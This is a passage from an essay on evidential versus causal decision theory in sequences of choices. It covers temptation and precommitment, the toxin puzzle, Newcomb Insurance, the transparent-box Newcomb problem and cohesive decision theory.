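An unlimited series also blocks the argument, because it has no last night from which to start. Suppose each night has a 90% chance of being followed by another. She can then expect nine more nights. If tonight's choice changes her probability of refusing on each of them by more than 1/9, EDT recommends refusing.

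But the lack of a last night doesn't show that tonight's choice is evidence about her later choices. She might be certain that she will drink every night whatever she does now, in which case EDT recommends drinking every night, as she expected. Or she might expect to refuse as long as her record is unbroken and to drink every night after a single lapse. Refusing tonight then indicates nine more refusals and drinking indicates none, so EDT recommends refusing, which also fits her expectation. In this second case her later choices depend on her record, so a causalist could recommend refusing too. If she knew which night was the last, she couldn't expect an unbroken record to keep her refusing to the end, because on that night she would have no reason to protect it.

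Even if she is unsure when the series will end, she can reason back from the last possible night if she knows there is one. If there can't be more than 20,000 nights, for example, she can start from night 20,000. Everitt and colleagues give their agent a fixed, finite lifetime to prevent its utilities from adding up to infinity, and this also gives it a last step. An agent that always looked a fixed number of steps ahead would never reach a last step, but they note that it could change its mind about its plans as time passed.

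A real drinker has a limited number of nights ahead of her, so she has to rely on doubt about how she will choose. Very little doubt is enough if the series is long. With the half-weight rule and 20,000 later nights, EDT would recommend refusing tonight as long as c was more than 1 in 20,000.

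## Can an agent make its later choices follow its present plan?

The drinker can't make her later choices tonight, so she looks for evidence about them, but she may be able to restrict them. She could pour away any alcohol in the house, or give a friend a large sum to keep if she drinks this week. Removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it is a form of precommitment.

Milder forms of precommitment can also work. *Guard against temptation* (Gold 2021) describes someone who wants one biscuit at teatime but knows that after eating it she will want another. She could bet a colleague that she will stop at one, announce it in the common room, or give away the rest of the packet. Without such a commitment she will abstain entirely, like the sophisticated television viewer, even though she prefers one biscuit to none before, during and after tea.

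### The price of precommitment

On the day before the first night, all the drinks are in the future, so the drinker values each at −0.25. If she is sure that she will otherwise drink on all N nights, she would accept an immediate loss of up to 0.25N to bind herself to refuse. For eight nights, that is 2. If the loss came on a later day, she would give it half weight too, so she would accept up to 4.

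She will pay less if she expects to resist anyway. If she thinks she will refuse on each night with probability r, binding herself prevents only N(1 − r) drinks, and is worth

0.25 × N × (1 − r)

With eight nights and an r of 0.7, she should give up at most 0.6 to bind herself. If she is overconfident and puts r at 0.9 when her record supports only 0.3, she will refuse to give up 0.5 to bind herself, even though doing so is worth 1.4 by the better estimate.

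Evidentialists and causalists can disagree about which r to use. Suppose someone offers to bind her for 0.8, and she thinks she would otherwise refuse on half the nights. CDT values binding at 1, so it recommends paying. But she may think that steady people tend to decline such offers, so she can expect to refuse on 70% of nights if she declines. EDT then values binding at only 0.6, so it recommends declining.

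If she waits until the first night, binding herself for all eight nights is worth at most 1.5, because she now wants tonight's drink. She would rather drink tonight and bind herself for the other seven. Having that option affects the evidential argument for refusing. With the earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, refusing tonight without binding herself is worth −0.525. If she can bind herself for the later nights at a loss of c, drinking tonight and doing so is worth 0.25 − c. EDT recommends this if c is less than 0.775.

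Ahmed's argument for resisting doesn't rely on anything outside the agent, so it can apply to people who cannot precommit. But it may give no reason to refuse tonight to someone who can easily restrict her later choices, because she doesn't need tonight's refusal as a sign that she will refuse later.

### Two ways of binding oneself

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two senses in which an agent can bind herself. She might have an extra option that takes her straight to the outcome of a plan, or she might have extra willpower, so that she always does what she planned.

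Extra options can benefit someone who follows EDT or CDT, but Meacham argues that extra willpower can't, as long as she keeps following the theory. If the theory recommends each step of her plan when the time comes, she would have taken those steps without the extra willpower. If it doesn't, she can carry out the plan only if she stops following the theory.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave an example in which being able to bind oneself helps a great deal. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Eve treats each choice as independent of the others. Whatever she does about the others, taking this piece can't change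 whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she takes it. She reasons this way about every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to take just the first hundred pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that nothing is wrong with Eve's decision theory, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

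He rejects this principle because adding the option to bind oneself changes the problem. Knowing everything would also help people avoid disasters, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice to ignorant people because its advice to omniscient people would have been good. Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, which applies when no theory could avoid the bad result without binding. This excuse doesn't cover Eve's case, because she could avoid her bad result by following a theory that required her to act as she would have bound herself to act.

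This seems right about the drinker too. If EDT leads her to drink every night, it is a weak defence that it would also have told her to buy a lock. Still, not every gap between the best plan and the recommended act is a fault in the theory. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will drink if she goes. EDT tells her to stay at home, although it ranks going and not drinking above staying in. He doesn't count this against EDT. Setting out on a plan when one may fail to follow it differs in value from following it perfectly.

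### Resolutions and the toxin puzzle

Making a resolution takes much less effort than using a lock. In Holton's theory of willpower, people form resolutions to overcome inclinations they expect to have later, and it can be rational not to reconsider those resolutions. But Holton accepts that if someone does reconsider and now judges that drinking is best, it is rational for her to change her mind. Gold sees a further problem, which is that someone who remembers resolving to refuse a second biscuit can easily infer that her judgement has probably shifted in favour of having one. It is odd to say that she should ignore a change of mind when she can see that it has probably happened.

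*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which someone benefits from forming an intention but not from acting on it. A billionaire shows her a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He offers to pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in her account hours before she was due to drink.

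Suppose the money has arrived. Drinking the toxin can't make her richer, and it gives her no evidence about the money either, since she can see her balance. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend not drinking it. If she foresees this at midnight, and can't intend to do something she believes she won't do, she won't get the million, even though she would gladly have drunk the toxin for it.

EDT can recommend drinking if, by the afternoon, she has forgotten what she intended and hasn't checked her account. Drinking might then be a sign that she had the intention at midnight. If the illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000, EDT recommends drinking when it raises her probability of being a millionaire by more than one percentage point. This reason disappears once she looks at her balance.

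Drinking might also be evidence about her later resolutions, and knowing her balance doesn't remove that evidence. In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum discuss a similar idea from Sarah Paul. Paul argues that breaking a decision gives someone evidence that her decisions don't determine what she does. This makes it harder for her to rely on them when she needs to resist temptation or cooperate with others.

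Suppose the billionaire will make the same offer next month. If drinking now raises the agent's chance of winning the second million by more than one percentage point, EDT recommends drinking. She may also care about keeping resolutions to exercise or stop smoking, which would give her more reason to drink. But if she already has a long record of keeping resolutions, keeping one more may be little evidence about what she will do later. And if the next offer is the last, she may foresee that she will have no reason to drink when the time comes, which would prevent her from forming the intention even if she had kept her resolution this time.

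In Paul's account, the evidence has an effect, because an agent's decisions become less effective when she loses trust in them. A causalist can count that effect, but only an evidentialist can also count what drinking reveals about how reliable she already is, since drinking doesn't make her more reliable.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum object to Paul's view as an account of how we ordinarily carry out decisions. Someone might decide in the morning to have a burrito for lunch because it will be delicious. On Paul's view, by noon she is eating it partly to protect her ability to make effective decisions, but that doesn't seem to be why people eat lunch. They add that controlling a later self by giving her a new reason can be a kind of coercion, as when a robber's threat gives the victim a reason to hand over her wallet. In their view, a person needs no extra reason to act on her own earlier decision,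 because she is the same person who made it.

That is convincing about the burrito, which is as delicious at noon as she expected, but the toxin case is different. The million was a reason to intend to drink the toxin but never a reason to drink it, so any reason she has to drink it in the afternoon must be a new one.

### Reasoning as one person over time

Gold's proposal that a person can reason as a team made up of herself at different times offers another way to follow a plan. It requires more than caring about one's later selves, because that concern may achieve nothing unless each self does her part. In one version of Jo's exam, she gains 10 if she studies on both days and nothing otherwise. Even if she gives both days equal weight, she should rest today if she expects to rest tomorrow, because studying today would lose her 3 and achieve nothing.

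Gold accepts that giving in can also be instrumentally rational, meaning that it can serve the agent's aims. If the biscuit eater identifies only with her present self, she should have a second biscuit, but if she identifies with the person over time, she should stop at one. Gold thinks that some other kind of reason is needed to show that she ought to resist.

In *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality*, Thoma (2018) objects to arguments that defend resisting temptation as cooperation between a person's selves. If the agent's preferences among her options set the standard of rationality, these arguments fail. If something else sets the standard, they either still fail or become redundant. The television viewer might illustrate both problems. Her selves would jointly do better if she stopped, but that doesn't change her preference for a second episode. If rationality instead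 requires her to follow her steady judgement that one episode is best, she has a reason to stop without any appeal to cooperation.

Gold could reply that identifying with the person over time gives the viewer different preferences to act on. But then the argument depends mainly on that identification, which Gold agrees instrumental rationality doesn't require. The evidential argument for refusing a drink avoids Thoma's objection because, if tonight's refusal is strong enough evidence of refusing on later nights, refusing is the option the drinker most prefers tonight.

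### Newcomb Insurance

The drinker abandons her plan because her preferences change. Another question is whether an agent who follows EDT, and whose basic preferences stay the same, could still abandon a plan she had ranked best. If no such agent ever does, EDT is dynamically consistent for agents with stable basic preferences.

Ahmed used a sequence he calls Newcomb Insurance to challenge CDT on this point. In it, an agent faces Newcomb's problem and then bets on the prediction. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* gives the payoffs for all four plans. The last column adds their values under EDT for a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

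| Plan | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on a right prediction | $125 | −$75 | $123 |
| One box, bet on a wrong prediction | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on a right prediction | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on a wrong prediction | $175 | −$25 | −$23 |

An evidentialist choosing a whole plan would take one box and bet that the prediction was right. She does the same if she chooses one step at a time. Whichever boxes she has taken, betting that the prediction was right is worth $24 and betting that it was wrong is worth −$24. She knows in advance that she will bet it was right, so she compares $123 for one box with $25 for two, and takes one.

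Let q be the probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Under CDT, taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong is worth $75, and taking two boxes with the same bet is worth $(200q − 25). Whatever q is, one of these plans is at least as good as both plans that bet on a right prediction. So a causalist who could choose a whole plan would want it to include a bet that the predictor was wrong. But once she has firmly chosen how many boxes to take, she is almost certain that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she bets that the predictor was right.

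In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz also lets the agent toss a fair coin in the first stage to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin but not how it will land. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an agent who could choose a whole plan would toss the coin and bet that the prediction is wrong. The opaque box would then have a 50% chance of being full, and she would expect $75. If she chooses one step at a time, she takes one box, bets that the prediction is right and gets $125.

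If this causalist had the power to bind her later choice, she shouldn't use it. Having the power would be a sign that the opaque box might well be empty, since she would then use the coin. Precommitment is usually worth paying for, or at worst useless, but here she does better without the power to precommit. An evidentialist would choose the $125 plan with or without that power.

CDT has other problems with sequences of choices. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, and extends it to a sequence in which the loss is certain. In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) traces one such problem to a mismatch in how causalists usually value present and future acts, and suggests a version of CDT that removes it.

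### When the box is visible

EDT has a problem when the agent learns something besides her own choice. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing this box full, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

Before seeing the boxes, she compares two plans. If she plans to leave the $1,000 when she sees the million, and to take it when she doesn't, her expected winnings are

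0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

If she plans to take both boxes whatever she sees, they are

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Leaving the $1,000 is the better plan by $979,010. But suppose she then sees that the box contains the million. Her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, because she is already certain. Taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so EDT recommends taking both. Since the predictor can foresee this, people who follow EDT will usually find the box empty.

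CDT recommends taking both boxes at either stage, provided the predictor has already made the prediction. Whatever is in the box, planning to take both is no worse and may be $1,000 better. A causalist usually ends up with $1,000 too, but doesn't change her mind about which plan is best.

An evidentialist who was sure she would otherwise take both boxes would pay up to $979,010 beforehand to bind herself. She would pay even after the prediction, because binding herself would be evidence that the predictor had foreseen it. A causalist would pay only before the prediction. Meacham observes that the Binding Principle would therefore excuse EDT in a very similar case, but wouldn't excuse CDT in the original Newcomb's problem if the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born.

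He also discusses a case from Arntzenius in which information costs evidentialists money. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever prediction she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causalist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7. Before she heard any predictions, the evidentialist would also have preferred the plan of always betting on the Yankees.

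### Where EDT is consistent

Gerard Rothfus proved a result in 2020 that explains why an agent following EDT keeps to her plan in Newcomb Insurance but not with the visible box. *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (Huttegger and Rothfus 2021) restates it. If an agent's values don't change and she updates her beliefs only on what she learns, EDT's ranking of two plans never reverses just because she has taken a step that both plans include. Both plans specified that step, so the ranking already reflected its significance. A reversal can happen only when she learns something about the world.

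The visible box gives her such information between the two choices, but Newcomb Insurance does not. The result doesn't apply to the drinker, whose values change as each drink comes near.

Whether EDT is inconsistent once information arrives depends on how it evaluates a plan with an "if" in it. EDT assigns values to propositions, so the agent must express her plan as something that could be true or false. One way is to treat "if the box is full, I leave the $1,000" as a material conditional, which is true whenever the box is empty or she leaves the money. Her plan then amounts to the claim that either the box is full and she leaves the $1,000, or it is empty and she takes it.

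On this reading, Rothfus showed that EDT can be dynamically inconsistent. A plan can be good news because it makes a good situation more likely, even though another plan would be better in each situation. Suppose the agent at first thinks she is as likely to leave the $1,000 as to take it if she sees the million. The news that one of the two parts of her plan will come true is worth about $498,000, while the same news about the plan of always taking both boxes is worth about $10,900. The first figure is well below $990,010 because people who would have taken both boxes also fit the plan if they find the box empty. It is still far higher than the second, but once she sees the million, the ranking reverses and taking both boxes comes out ahead.

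Huttegger and Rothfus prefer another reading, based on Richard Bradley's theory of conditionals. The agent evaluates each part of the plan supposing that its condition in fact holds, then adds up the results. They prove that this makes EDT dynamically consistent, and they think it fits how people plan. For example, someone who is very sure that a prestigious law firm won't offer her a job may suspect that if it does, the job is worse than she thought. When she plans how to respond to an offer, she should consider what she would learn from actually getting one.

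In the visible-box case, this reading makes EDT consistent by changing the initial ranking. Taking both is better by $1,000 whether the box is in fact full or empty, so the agent plans from the start to take both and sticks to that plan. However, she will probably leave with only $1,000. An evidentialist may also find it odd to ignore what her plan indicates about whether the box is full, since evidence of that kind led her to one-box in the original problem.

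In *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), Rothfus argues that, under the assumptions about belief used to charge EDT and CDT with dynamic inconsistency, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge. Someone who gives up EDT because of this charge would therefore have to reject one of the postulates, question the assumptions, or accept that a rational agent can be dynamically inconsistent.

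### Judging each moment separately

One way to accept that an agent's later choices may not follow its present plan is to adopt time-slice rationality, Hedden's view that only present decisions can be rational or irrational. DiGiovanni applies this view to the visible box. The agent has different evidence before and after she sees the boxes, so the earlier and later agents are different decision-makers, even if they want the same things. The earlier agent should bind the later one if she can. But merely intending that the later agent will leave the $1,000 doesn't bind her, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

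Intentions often influence what we do later, but DiGiovanni argues that ordinary cases are easier because something has made the planned act more attractive by the time we act. Someone who works up the willpower to go to the gym may find, once there, that she would rather exercise than go home. Someone who has promised to keep a secret may feel bad about telling it. But it is hard to imagine someone looking at a million dollars and feeling worse about taking another thousand.

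On this view, the agent who takes both visible boxes makes no mistake. She can regret that she couldn't commit earlier to leaving the $1,000, but leaving it now wouldn't change that.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, points out that standard decision theory gives a special place to the perspective of the time of decision. Meacham describes an alternative that doesn't, which he calls cohesive decision theory. The agent considers complete policies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem she might face. She evaluates a policy s using the probabilities and values she had at the beginning, written P₀ and u₀. In its evidential form, the value of s is

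Σ P₀(w | s) × u₀(w)

where the sum runs over all the ways the world might be. She then does whatever the best policy recommends in her present situation. With the visible box, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, so she leaves it. In the baseball case, she bets on the Yankees whatever the predictor tells her. She acts as she would have bound herself to act, but she doesn't need to have made a plan or even to have thought about the problem beforehand.

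DiGiovanni objects that such a policy is best only from the perspective of someone still uncertain about the box. The agent looking at the million isn't uncertain, so telling her to use the earlier perspective assumes the point at issue. Meacham, in turn, objects to asking why she should follow her initial beliefs rather than do what is reasonable given her current ones. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility now, the question assumes that standard decision theory is correct. He thinks we should judge the theories by how plausible their recommendations are.

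It isn't obvious which beliefs should count as initial. An agent's literal first beliefs seem an arbitrary choice. Meacham prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. But nobody has ever been in that position, so DiGiovanni thinks there may be no earlier self who would have wanted to bind the agent. He does accept that an agent could sensibly precommit by convincing herself in advance to follow the best policy, provided that this works.

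The drinker's problem is harder for this approach than the visible box. The agent facing the boxes wants money throughout, so she only has to set aside something she has learned, whereas the drinker would have to set aside what she wants. If she uses her values from the day before the first night, the best policy is to refuse every night, and cohesive decision theory tells her to refuse tonight whether or not refusing is evidence of anything. But Meacham also describes a version that uses the agent's current values. Under that version, the policy she values most tonight is to drink now and refuse on all later nights, so she drinks. Her values will have changed again by tomorrow, and she will drink then too.
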